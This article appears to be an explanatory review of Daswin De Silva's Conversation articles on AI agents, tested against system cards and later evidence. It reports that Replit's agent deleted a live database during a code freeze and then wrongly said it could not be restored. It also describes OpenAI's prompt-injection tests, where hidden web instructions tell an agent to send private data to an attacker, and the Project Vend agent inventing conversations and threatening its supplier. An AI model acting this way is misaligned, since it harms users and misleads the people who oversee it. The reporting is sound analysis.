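# Daswin De Silva's Explainers on New Generative AI Systems in The Conversation

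## Who Daswin De Silva is and what he has written for The Conversation

Daswin De Silva is professor of AI and analytics and director of AI strategy at La Trobe University in Melbourne, Australia. He has written about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to instructions, for The Conversation, a news site where academics explain current events to the public. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made this kind of AI familiar to most people. De Silva's fullest article on the subject, from July 2025, is about AI agents, systems that pursue goals with some autonomy. He wrote it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent.

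Most of the systems he writes about are built on a large language model, a neural network (a program of many simple connected units, whose connections change during training) trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. In The Conversation's August 2023 article *Snapchat's creepy AI blunder reminds us that chatbots aren't people*, De Silva wrote that the model analyses associations between billions of words, sentences and paragraphs to predict what should come next. He quoted OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who called a large language model "just a really, really good next-word predictor". Developers then adjust the model using feedback from people, who are often poorly paid, and De Silva credited this stage with making chatbots sound human in conversation. He also wrote that image generators are built on large language models, which is too broad. Most image generators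 of that time made the picture with a diffusion model, a different kind of network, and used a language model at most to interpret the request.

A hallucination is false or invented output that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations happen because the model generates text by predicting likely next words, so it can produce a plausible court case or journal article whether or not one exists.

People who talk about AI now tend to mean generative AI, but much of De Silva's own research is on the older, non-generative kind. Search engines have long used non-generative machine learning to rank results, so nobody can really use one "without AI", as ADM+S's *I don't want AI in my online search* explains.

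### His research

dblp's *Daswin De Silva*, his entry in an online bibliography of computer science, runs from 2009 to 2026 and lists 45 journal articles and 45 conference papers. The early ones concern programs that learn gradually from text, patterns in household electricity data, and websites that give patients health information. A more technical line of work runs alongside these. De Silva and his frequent co-author Damminda Alahakoon have published many papers on self-organising maps, neural networks that group similar data together without anyone labelling it first. With the researcher Evgeny Osipov and others he has also worked on vector symbolic architectures, which represent information as very long lists of numbers and combine those lists by simple arithmetic.

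He was working on chatbots well before ChatGPT. In 2019 he co-wrote a paper on making industrial chatbots aware of a user's emotions, and in 2022 one on a mental health chatbot that supports patients between appointments. After ChatGPT came out, he and his colleagues quickly began working with the new models, and in 2023 they published a paper on adding ChatGPT to existing chatbots in energy systems. In 2024 they described a chatbot made of several cooperating agents, which looks up documents before it answers and helps people plan for net-zero emissions. In 2025 they wrote about generative AI agents that detect sleep apnea at the bedside and coach the patient.

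De Silva had already helped design some agents when he explained them to the public in July 2025. As a researcher who builds applications on top of language models, he is well qualified to say what an agent is and how its parts fit together, but that experience gives him no special knowledge of the tests that OpenAI or its competitors run before a release.

Education and regulation make up a smaller part of the list. He co-wrote guidelines on ChatGPT and academic integrity in 2023, a design for a university module in AI literacy in 2024, and in 2025 a critique of risk-based AI regulation, which places stricter legal duties on more dangerous uses.

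In 2023, De Silva was an associate professor and deputy director of La Trobe's Centre for Data Analytics and Cognition. By the time ScienceAlert republished his article on AI agents in 2025, his byline listed him as a professor with a role in AI strategy.

### The Forbes Australia essay of January 2023

About two months after ChatGPT's release, De Silva took a position on it in an essay for Forbes Australia. La Trobe University's copy, *How to learn to work with AI and not avoid it* (2023), is dated 31 January. He began with a short history of how levers, engines and computers each took over some human labour, physical or mental. He wrote that AI continues this series, except that the automation itself is becoming intelligent.

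His main example came from education, where students were using ChatGPT to do their assignments and teachers could use it to mark them and write feedback. He described this as disruption at "both ends of a bilateral contract", and concluded that anyone not close to retirement had to learn to work with AI.

De Silva proposed that schools and universities adapt to ChatGPT as they had adapted to the calculator. Teachers would hand out ChatGPT's answer along with the question, and students would improve on it with their own arguments and conclusions. He thought this was highly likely to raise the abilities of a whole class, because classrooms are short of time and resources and students would have access at any hour to "an equal or better intelligence".

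That was a lot to claim for the ChatGPT of January 2023, which often produced false information. De Silva cited no trial of the method and did not mention hallucination in the essay. A student who starts from a flawed answer has to know enough to find the flaws, and beginners often don't. The exercise could still work if the teacher asked students to look for errors, but De Silva described the task as refining the answer rather than checking it.

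He expected AI to reach every kind of workplace, and he told reluctant readers to treat it as competition they needed to understand, quoting Sun Tzu on knowing one's enemy. He recommended that learners start with their own needs by working out what AI could do in their field. They should then read widely in reputable sources, compare courses by their outcomes, cost, time and reviews, and apply the lessons to a real task or a small prototype. He added that building AI had become easier because it now largely involved configuring existing blocks of code.

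To help readers see what AI is for, he offered a scheme from a 2022 paper he wrote with Alahakoon. It reduces all AI to four capabilities: prediction, classification, association and optimisation. The scheme omits generation, although ChatGPT prompted the essay. ChatGPT could be classed under prediction because it predicts the next word, but that label would not lead anyone to expect a machine that writes essays.

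His guidelines on oversight and evaluation apply to AI that supports creative work or decisions. He wanted people to monitor the output closely so that it respects cultural and social norms. He also wanted everyone affected to know that AI is involved, even if that means adding a footnote to an email written by ChatGPT, and organisations to evaluate the system continuously on more than one measure. For AI that joins a team, such as a factory robot working beside people or a "devil's advocate" in the boardroom, he wanted all of this and the ability to converse and take part in joint decisions.

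The footnote rule is specific enough to follow. The others are less specific, since De Silva did not say which measures he had in mind or who should do the monitoring. He gave social propriety as the reason for monitoring and did not mention factual error, a noticeable gap compared with his later articles, where errors matter much more.

He also wrote practical advice for researchers. His contributor page at Times Higher Education, a British higher-education magazine, features *Three ways to leverage ChatGPT and other generative AI in research*, a guide he wrote with his La Trobe colleague Mona El-Ayoubi. El-Ayoubi also co-authored the papers on academic integrity and AI literacy.

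### How The Conversation works

The Conversation pairs academic authors with journalists. Its professional editors work with experts from universities, research institutes and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, to bring their knowledge to the public, according to the site's own description, reproduced in Hong Kong Free Press' *Author Archives*. Other outlets can republish the articles for free under a Creative Commons licence, which sets standard terms for reuse.

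Outlets abroad republish De Silva's articles, often under new headlines. TechCentral in South Africa ran his piece on Snapchat as *Bots can be brutal* (2023), with The Conversation in the byline. The Hans India ran his piece on agents as *AI agents may replace human workers and also go wrong*. The original headline mentioned what agents can do and how they can go wrong, but not jobs. An editor chose to lead with jobs, which is not unfair, because De Silva named the loss of human work as the main risk from agents.

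Timing limits these articles more than headlines do. When a company launches an AI system, it has usually written most of the available material about it. Outside researchers have had at most a few days with the product, and independent tests come later. An academic who writes that week can explain the underlying technology from their own knowledge, but has to take the list of features, the performance figures and often the risk assessment from the developer. An editor can make the article clearer and ask where a claim comes from, but neither the editor nor the academic can supply test results that don't exist yet.

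Marcel Scharth, a lecturer in business analytics at the University of Sydney, faced the same limit when he wrote The Conversation's explainers on OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. In *ChatGPT now better at faking human emotion*, Scharth (2024) judged GPT-4o significantly more useful than the older GPT-3.5 for work and education. He added that the impact would become more apparent over time, and little more could be said about it in the week of the launch.

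De Silva's article on agents shows the same dependence. Its second paragraph describes ChatGPT agent in OpenAI's words, as a system that "thinks and acts". He took the precautions a careful author can take at a launch by attributing the phrase to OpenAI and later pointing out that the company had not published the data behind one of its statements about risk.

### His articles on generative AI

Two of The Conversation's articles on generative AI are De Silva's, and only the second followed the release of a new system.

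| Article | Date | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| *Snapchat's creepy AI blunder reminds us that chatbots aren't people* | August 2023 | A fault in Snapchat's chatbot, My AI |
| *AI agents are here* | July 2025 | OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent |

La Trobe University credits him with the first article in *La Trobe opinions*, a list of commentary by its academics. My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, ran on ChatGPT's technology. In August 2023 it posted an image of what looked like a wall and a ceiling, then stopped replying to users. Some people wondered whether it had become sentient. The company blamed a "temporary outage".

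De Silva suggested that a hallucination, a cyberattack or an ordinary operational error could have caused the fault, and wrote that the public might never find out. The term "hallucination" fits poorly here, since a stray picture of a ceiling contains no false claim. De Silva was more interested in how quickly some users had decided that a program was conscious than in the cause of the fault. He attributed their reaction to chatbots designed to seem human, developers who explain too little, and a public that knows too little about how the systems work.

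In August he again proposed education as the remedy, this time so that convincing chatbots would not mislead people, whereas in January he had wanted to help them keep up at work. He called for compulsory AI literacy in schools, universities and organisations, with free access for everyone else. He had asked for a disclosure footnote in January as a matter of good practice, and he now observed that no law required Australian businesses to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. He endorsed a mix of moderate rules and education, which he attributed to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and warned that too much regulation could stunt innovation.

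The second article, *AI agents are here*, appeared in The Conversation almost two years later. An Indian trade site's copy is datelined Melbourne, 28 July, and the rest of the headline is about "what they can do – and how they can go wrong". By mid-August, a New York University site that collects news for social workers had posted an extract about the risks (Information for Practice, *AI agents are here*, 2025). De Silva presented ChatGPT agent as part of a third phase of generative AI, after chatbots and assistants, and surveyed a year of competing products before discussing their faults. His advice had hardly changed since the Forbes essay. He told readers to start using agents, perhaps build one, and learn where they fail. He may well have written other pieces for The Conversation, but the July 2025 article is the main evidence for his views on new AI systems.

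## Chatbots, assistants and agents: the capabilities he described and the pace of progress

In his July 2025 article, De Silva divided generative AI into three phases: chatbots, assistants and agents. Chatbots such as ChatGPT came first, and he thought their conversational interface limited what people could do with them. Assistants, or copilots, use the same large language models to carry out tasks while a person instructs and supervises them. Agents pursue goals "with varying degrees of autonomy", so they have to work out some of the tasks themselves.

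In his account, agents also have reasoning and memory, and they use software tools such as web browsers, spreadsheets and payment systems. Several agents may work as a team on a complex problem, communicating to plan, schedule and coordinate the work.

He did not explain how a program that predicts words can operate a browser, which most agents do in a loop. The developer gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model generates a command in a fixed format, for example to open a certain web page. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues that longer text with another command or, when the goal seems complete, a final answer. Memory can be as simple as notes that the software saves and later adds to the input. De Silva could tell readers to build an agent "with just five lines of code" because LangChain, a programming framework,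 provides the loop ready-made, and the five lines only connect it to an AI company's model.

De Silva also did not explain how a next-word predictor became able to reason. Much of the change came from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o3 is one such model, and ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document OpenAI released with the agent.

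### Where assistants end and agents begin

The three phases show newcomers simply what has changed for users, who at first could only ask questions, later could hand over tasks, and can now hand over goals. Assistants and agents are harder to tell apart, and De Silva puts some of his own examples in the wrong category.

Under the heading "Agents in the office", De Silva wrote that agents were already finding practical applications. His first example was the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, which had bought subscriptions to Microsoft Copilot, but copilots are assistants by his definition. Telstra (2024) announced in August that it was investing in 21,000 Copilot licences, and reported that early users used it to summarise meetings, emails and chat threads and to write first drafts. A person requests each task and can check the result. The technology news site iTnews called the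 product an "AI assistant" in *Telstra claims Australia's largest Copilot for M365 deployment*. Microsoft's product names add to the confusion, since De Silva also listed Copilot agents and the Copilot coding agent, which are agents.

He then wrote that, according to the company, Copilot's summaries and drafts save Telstra's staff an average of 1–2 hours a week. Telstra had claimed only that most of the 300 early adopters in a trial, which iTnews reported lasted 12 months, said in a survey that they saved one to two hours a week. These were users' own estimates, and the average across the staff could be lower or higher. Early adopters also tend to be keener on a tool than later users. When Telstra published the figure, it was still proposing a phased rollout after consulting employees and unions. Even at face value, the saving is roughly 3 to 5% of a 38-hour week, and it is evidence about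 an assistant rather than an agent.

De Silva's other office example, the Canberra construction firm Geocon, fits better. Geocon was using an interactive AI agent to manage defects in its apartment developments, though De Silva gave no results.

De Silva called ChatGPT agent an agent but noted that OpenAI prescribes active human supervision, which is characteristic of an assistant in his scheme. At launch, ChatGPT agent asked for permission before it bought anything, and the user had to keep watching during certain critical tasks, such as sending an email, a feature OpenAI called "Watch Mode". OpenAI had also trained it to refuse bank transfers.

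It still makes sense to call the system an agent, because it chose its own steps and tools. A developer can give a system a lot of freedom to choose its steps but little to act without approval, or the reverse. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, treats agency as a spectrum. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and the developer controls everything. A spectrum fits De Silva's phrase "varying degrees of autonomy" better than three phases do. It also fits ChatGPT agent, which people switched on from a menu in the middle of an ordinary chatbot conversation.

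### ChatGPT agent

De Silva described ChatGPT agent in two sentences, as a combination of OpenAI's Operator and Deep Research in "a single more powerful system". Operator could scroll, click and type on websites but could not analyse material in depth or write detailed reports. Deep Research could analyse and summarise but could not log in to a website or click through it to refine its results. OpenAI explained in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that it combined the two after noticing that many of the requests people gave Operator were better suited to Deep Research.

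The new system worked on a virtual computer with a visual browser, a faster text-only browser and a terminal for running programs by typed command. Users could also connect it to apps such as Gmail. It could open a web page, download a file, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser, while the virtual computer kept everything the task needed. OpenAI's sample requests included planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, and analysing three competitors and making slides about them. Users could interrupt a task at any point or schedule a finished one to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning.

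These features match De Silva's description of agents as tool users, but they do not include teamwork between agents, since OpenAI described a single model that does all the work.

"More powerful" accurately describes the range of tasks, but OpenAI kept the original Deep Research available for people who preferred its longer, more detailed answers. OpenAI also warned that the slides could look rudimentary and that the system still made mistakes.

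De Silva left out all of the launch results. OpenAI published the following, among others:

| Test | Material | ChatGPT agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions in many subjects | 41.6% | 44.4% when it made up to eight attempts and submitted the one it was most confident in |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Unpublished mathematics problems | 27.4% | Well above o3 and o4-mini, which had fewer tools |
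| BrowseComp | Information that is hard to find on the web | 68.9% | Deep Research: 51.5% |
| SpreadsheetBench | Edits to spreadsheets based on real cases | 45.5% | Copilot in Excel: 20.0%; people: 71.3% |

OpenAI also tested the agent on professional tasks, such as finding usable water wells for a hydrogen plant. Experts judged its work as good as or better than that of skilled people in roughly half the cases.

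OpenAI, the developer, made most of these measurements itself. For FrontierMath, OpenAI ran the agent and Epoch AI, a research organisation, graded the answers. OpenAI had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 questions. In the spreadsheet test, OpenAI used different office software from the test's creators and said this could slightly change the scores.

The spreadsheet result would have helped De Silva's readers most. The agent scored more than twice as high as Microsoft's assistant but still got over half of the tasks wrong, far more than people did. Someone deciding whether to let an agent edit the household budget needs to know both facts. De Silva complained that OpenAI had withheld risk data, so it is a little odd that he left out the performance data it had published.

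### The other products

De Silva dated the rise of agents to October 2024, when the American company Anthropic gave its chatbot Claude the ability to operate a computer much as a person does. Claude could search several sources of data, find the relevant information and submit an online form. Operator followed, as did Microsoft's Copilot agents, Google's Vertex AI and Meta's Llama agents. De Silva reported what these products were for but gave no success rates. Vertex AI is an odd entry because it is a cloud platform for building AI applications, and Google launched it in 2021.

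He was more critical of the startup Cluely, calling its "cheat at anything" agent "somewhat unhinged" and saying it had yet to deliver meaningful results. The search agent from Genspark, a Chinese startup, returned a one-page overview with links to tasks such as finding the best shopping deals. De Silva compared the overview to what Google already offered, and by his own definition the product looks closer to a search engine than to a system that pursues goals.

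He put coding agents at the forefront, naming Microsoft's Copilot coding agent and OpenAI's Codex. He wrote that they can independently write, evaluate and commit code (save it to a project's shared history), and check human-written code for errors and slowness. He cited no tests of how well they do this, but there is good reason to expect agents to program well. A computer can check whether a program works by running it, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a huge number of coding problems without a person grading each answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics.

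De Silva appears to have made an error in his account of Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup. He wrote that the company had demonstrated Manus "buying real estate". In the March 2025 launch video, as Asia Times described it, Manus searched for a New York property for sale within a given budget. It also analysed ten résumés and calculated how closely the prices of three technology stocks moved together. According to TechFinitive's *Manus proves Chinese can hype AI just as much as the US*, Manus researched neighbourhoods and schools and worked out budgets as part of the property search. SiliconANGLE (2025) also describes a search, for an apartment, that took crime rates, weather and commute times into account. De Silva and SiliconANGLE call the company Monica, whereas Asia Times and TechFinitive call it Butterfly Effect.

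De Silva may have meant that Manus helped with buying a property. But his wording could lead readers to think that an agent had already signed a contract and paid for a home, which would be a far bigger step than drawing up a shortlist. He did leave out the company's claim that Manus beat OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants.

His boldest claim was that agents can use search and summarisation to do research that "might take a human expert days". His examples were Deep Research, which carries out online research in many steps, and Google's AI "co-scientist", a team of agents that aims to help scientists come up with ideas and research proposals. He did not report any discovery made with the co-scientist.

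OpenAI's launch results partly support the claim. FrontierMath problems often take expert mathematicians hours or days, and ChatGPT agent solved about a quarter of those in the test, but solving a mathematics problem is very different from searching and summarising. BrowseComp is closer, since it tests whether an agent can find obscure facts, though an expert's report also has to weigh them. The professional tasks are closest, and the agent matched or beat people on them about half of the time. An agent can certainly read more pages in an hour than an expert can in a day, but in July 2025 it was much less certain that its report would be as good as the expert's.

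### The pace of progress

De Silva presented agents as a new phase and called the months before his article "a year of rapid development", citing the list of launches as support. The list is good evidence that companies were competing, but it gives little indication of how much the systems had improved, because it counts weak and strong products equally. He expected agents to become more capable and more common in workplaces and daily life, but gave no date or measure for either.

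In *Evolution not revolution*, Scharth (2023) described GPT-4 as essentially a scaled-up GPT-3.5 with safety improvements, and noted that human judges preferred its answers to those of the most advanced GPT-3.5 only about 61% of the time. De Silva, by contrast, saw a new phase, but gave no comparable figure to show how large the step was.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that in 2025 the first agents might join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". Palazzolo and Muppidi called this overly optimistic in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*. De Silva's caution about dates helped him avoid that mistake, but his forecast, which had no date or measure, was also very hard to get wrong.

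He could have measured the pace of progress with time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had first published in March 2025, four months before his article. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour has a time horizon of an hour, even if it finishes them in minutes.

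Within weeks of De Silva's article, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this measure at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than before, and saw no very large jumps. His account is more exact and more sober than the phrase "rapid development".

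The estimates depend on the tasks used. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Estimates for single models are even less certain. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published account, gives 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The margin of error for Opus runs from under 2 hours to over 20.

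Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on METR's new and harder tasks with checkable answers. So AI systems can now do some work that takes a skilled person days, at least in software and with a 50% success rate. The horizon was around two hours when De Silva made a similar claim about online research in 2025. METR's software tasks don't test online research, but his claim looks premature for 2025 and much more reasonable now.

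Doubling the time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By mid-2025 the best models had already passed this easier range.

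Progress is also less impressive on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. De Silva's article discussed coding agents and research agents together without mentioning that AI is much stronger where a computer can check the answer.

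Consumer agents have also developed quickly. OpenAI has since marked its launch post for ChatGPT agent as outdated. In July 2026 it released ChatGPT Work, an agent for whole workflows. The agent was available through the desktop app on every plan, including the free one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*. Two months later OpenAI launched Dots, always-on personal agents that each have their own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

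Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, but only through accounts the user has given them access to. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, described them as working "without any supervision or assistance". ChatGPT agent required users to watch while it sent an email, so Dots come much closer than it did to the autonomy in De Silva's definition.

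Dots needed so much computing power that OpenAI at first offered them only on a $100-a-month plan. On 2 December 2026 it opened them to subscribers who pay $20, and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI had begun to send different tasks to different models, some of them cheaper to run. On the company's own test of everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, one of its newer models, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks. Meta and a startup called Instinct sell similar agents. De Silva had expected agents to become more capable and more present in daily life, and both happened within 17 months of his article.

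## The limitations and risks he flagged

De Silva wrote in July 2025 that the main risk from agents "at present" was technological displacement, the loss of human work to machines. He also warned about weapons, hallucinations, cyberattacks, compounding errors, over-reliance and the cost of energy. He gave most of these risks only a sentence or two, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already published much of the evidence a reader would need to judge them.

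### Biological and chemical weapons

According to De Silva, OpenAI called ChatGPT agent "high risk" because it might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but had not published the data behind this. He was wrong about the data, because the system card that OpenAI published on 17 July, eleven days before his article, contains a long series of test results on biology.

OpenAI rated the agent "High capability", not "high risk". Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe dangers, a model has High capability in this field if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Capability is what a model could do without safeguards, whereas risk takes them into account. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition, but applied the rating as a precaution because its earlier models were already close to the threshold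 and the agent was slightly better. Fortune (2025) also overstated the rating, reporting that it meant the model could give novices meaningful help.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, the agent scored no higher than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40%. The agent did better than the other models at repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but worse than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. The agent got four right and o3 averaged 1.5, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually failed, so o3 was bound to score badly.

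Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that OpenAI had set up not to refuse requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. But it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Beginners would still need practical skills.

De Silva could fairly have complained that outsiders can't check all of this. OpenAI kept its full report on safeguards internal, partly because it contains information that attackers could use. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an MIT survey of what developers disclose, credits SecureBio with external testing but notes that OpenAI did not disclose the datasets for its cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI did publish some of the evidence, so De Silva could have told readers how strong it was instead of treating the most severe danger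 on his list as too hard to judge.

OpenAI has used the rating regularly since, taking the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model the following month. In August 2026 it treated two GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry, whereas ChatGPT agent had stayed below the cybersecurity threshold.

The July 2025 system card also includes figures for hallucinations and cyberattacks, which De Silva mentioned without giving numbers. ChatGPT agent answered 7.9% of a set of short factual questions wrongly, compared with 4.6% for o3 with web access, although OpenAI suspected that the answer key was wrong in some cases.

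Agents are especially vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. In one of OpenAI's tests, the hidden instructions told the agent to fetch private data and send it to the attacker. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the version of Operator based on o3. The test left out filters, confirmation requests and other defences that OpenAI added, so the finished product was probably safer than the model was in this test. But the model was easier to fool in this way than its predecessor, which matters to anyone considering connecting it to their email.

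### Project Vend

De Silva cited Project Vend as an example of how agents fail in practice. In that project, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop for office staff. He wrote that the project failed, with funny but shocking hallucinations, and ended with a fridge full of tungsten cubes instead of food.

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, set up in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the model, acted as its wholesaler.

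The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others joined in, and the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and gave discounts to many people who pressed for them. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had hallucinated.

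On 31 March the agent hallucinated a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what had caused the episode.

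De Silva was right about the hallucinations. But Anthropic does not describe a fridge full of cubes instead of food, and the shop also sold soft drinks and fruit. His comic version omits a more useful lesson: poor pricing and a readiness to please customers caused much of the loss. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. The employees were also trying to make Claude misbehave, so an ordinary shop might have lost less.

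Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase in which the company used newer models, gave the agent customer records and a constant view of what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before answering requests. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. The agent still came close to agreeing to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. It also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. People had to resolve such situations and stock the shelves.

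Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep the shopkeeper in check. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. De Silva had described teamwork as part of what made agents more capable, but a team of similar agents can repeat a mistake instead of catching it.

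### The deleted database

De Silva also cited a coding agent that deleted a developer's entire database and afterwards stated that it had "panicked". The developer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. In July 2025 he was testing an agent from Replit when it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). At the time, the live system was under a code freeze, an order to change nothing in it.

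The agent at first told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. De Silva mentioned only the deletion, although Lemkin's post about the recovery, which LatestLY quotes, is dated 18 July, ten days before De Silva's article.

The agent said it had "panicked" when Lemkin questioned it about what it had done, according to Tom's Hardware. The software engineer Sean Goedecke noted in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had pressed the agent hard, even asking for a grovelling letter of apology. When an angry user demands an explanation, a language model continues that text, and a confession of panic is a likely continuation.

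The statement shows that the model can produce a humanlike excuse under questioning, but not that it felt anything or even had access to the real causes of what it did. A record of the commands would be much better evidence. The same agent had also been wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was far easier to check. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, attributes such confident answers mostly to a model's design and the limits of its training.

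In 2023 De Silva criticised people for rushing to see consciousness in a faulty Snapchat chatbot. Here he put "panicked" in quotation marks without explaining it, so a reader could easily mistake the word for a sign of consciousness.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Separating the databases protects the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions, because the agent can no longer access that data.

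### Compounding errors

De Silva warned that compounding errors can quickly take an agent off course and cause harm. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, the chance of finishing is:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

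An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step therefore completes only about 36% of these tasks. With 99% reliability at each step it completes 82%, and it needs about 99.5% to complete 90%.

In practice, the steps are seldom independent, and one mistake does not always ruin the task. A coding agent that gets an error message can often fix the fault, so it does better than the calculation suggests. But an early mistake stays in the text the model works from and can lead to more, as when the Project Vend agent made up a conversation and then kept making things up through the night.

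Supervision helps a lot. If a supervisor catches half of the mistakes before they do harm, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5% and the agent completes about 60% of the tasks. A second copy of the same model would probably catch fewer, since it tends to make the same mistakes. OpenAI relied on the user instead. In its tests, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of all actions that required it. OpenAI thought flaws in the test had made the 91% figure too low.

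### The loss of jobs

De Silva wrote that as agents improve, they may replace workers in many sectors and speed up the decline of entry-level white-collar jobs. He also described displacement as the main risk "at present", which is odd because both claims are forecasts.

A month later, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records from the American company ADP. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other occupations since late 2022, even after the researchers accounted for troubles at particular firms. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners but does not prove it.

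The Budget Lab at Yale (2025) looked at the whole American workforce in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* and found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small share of all workers.

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found in November 2026 that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs, as Axios (November 2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, not from layoffs. The report names AI only as a possible cause, and a comparison with a trend can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes since the pandemic.

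Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Companies choose which reason to give, and some may blame AI rather than admit weak sales. The count also misses jobs that companies decided not to fill, which is where the Burning Glass report found the problem.

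Later evidence has supported De Silva's concern about entry-level work. The evidence that agents are the cause is weaker, because both declines began in 2022 or 2023, when most people used generative AI only as a chatbot.

### Over-reliance and energy costs

De Silva also warned that people may rely too much on agents and hand over important thinking to them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied a similar risk among nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The study covered a chatbot, but an agent that completes the whole task leaves its user even less to practise.

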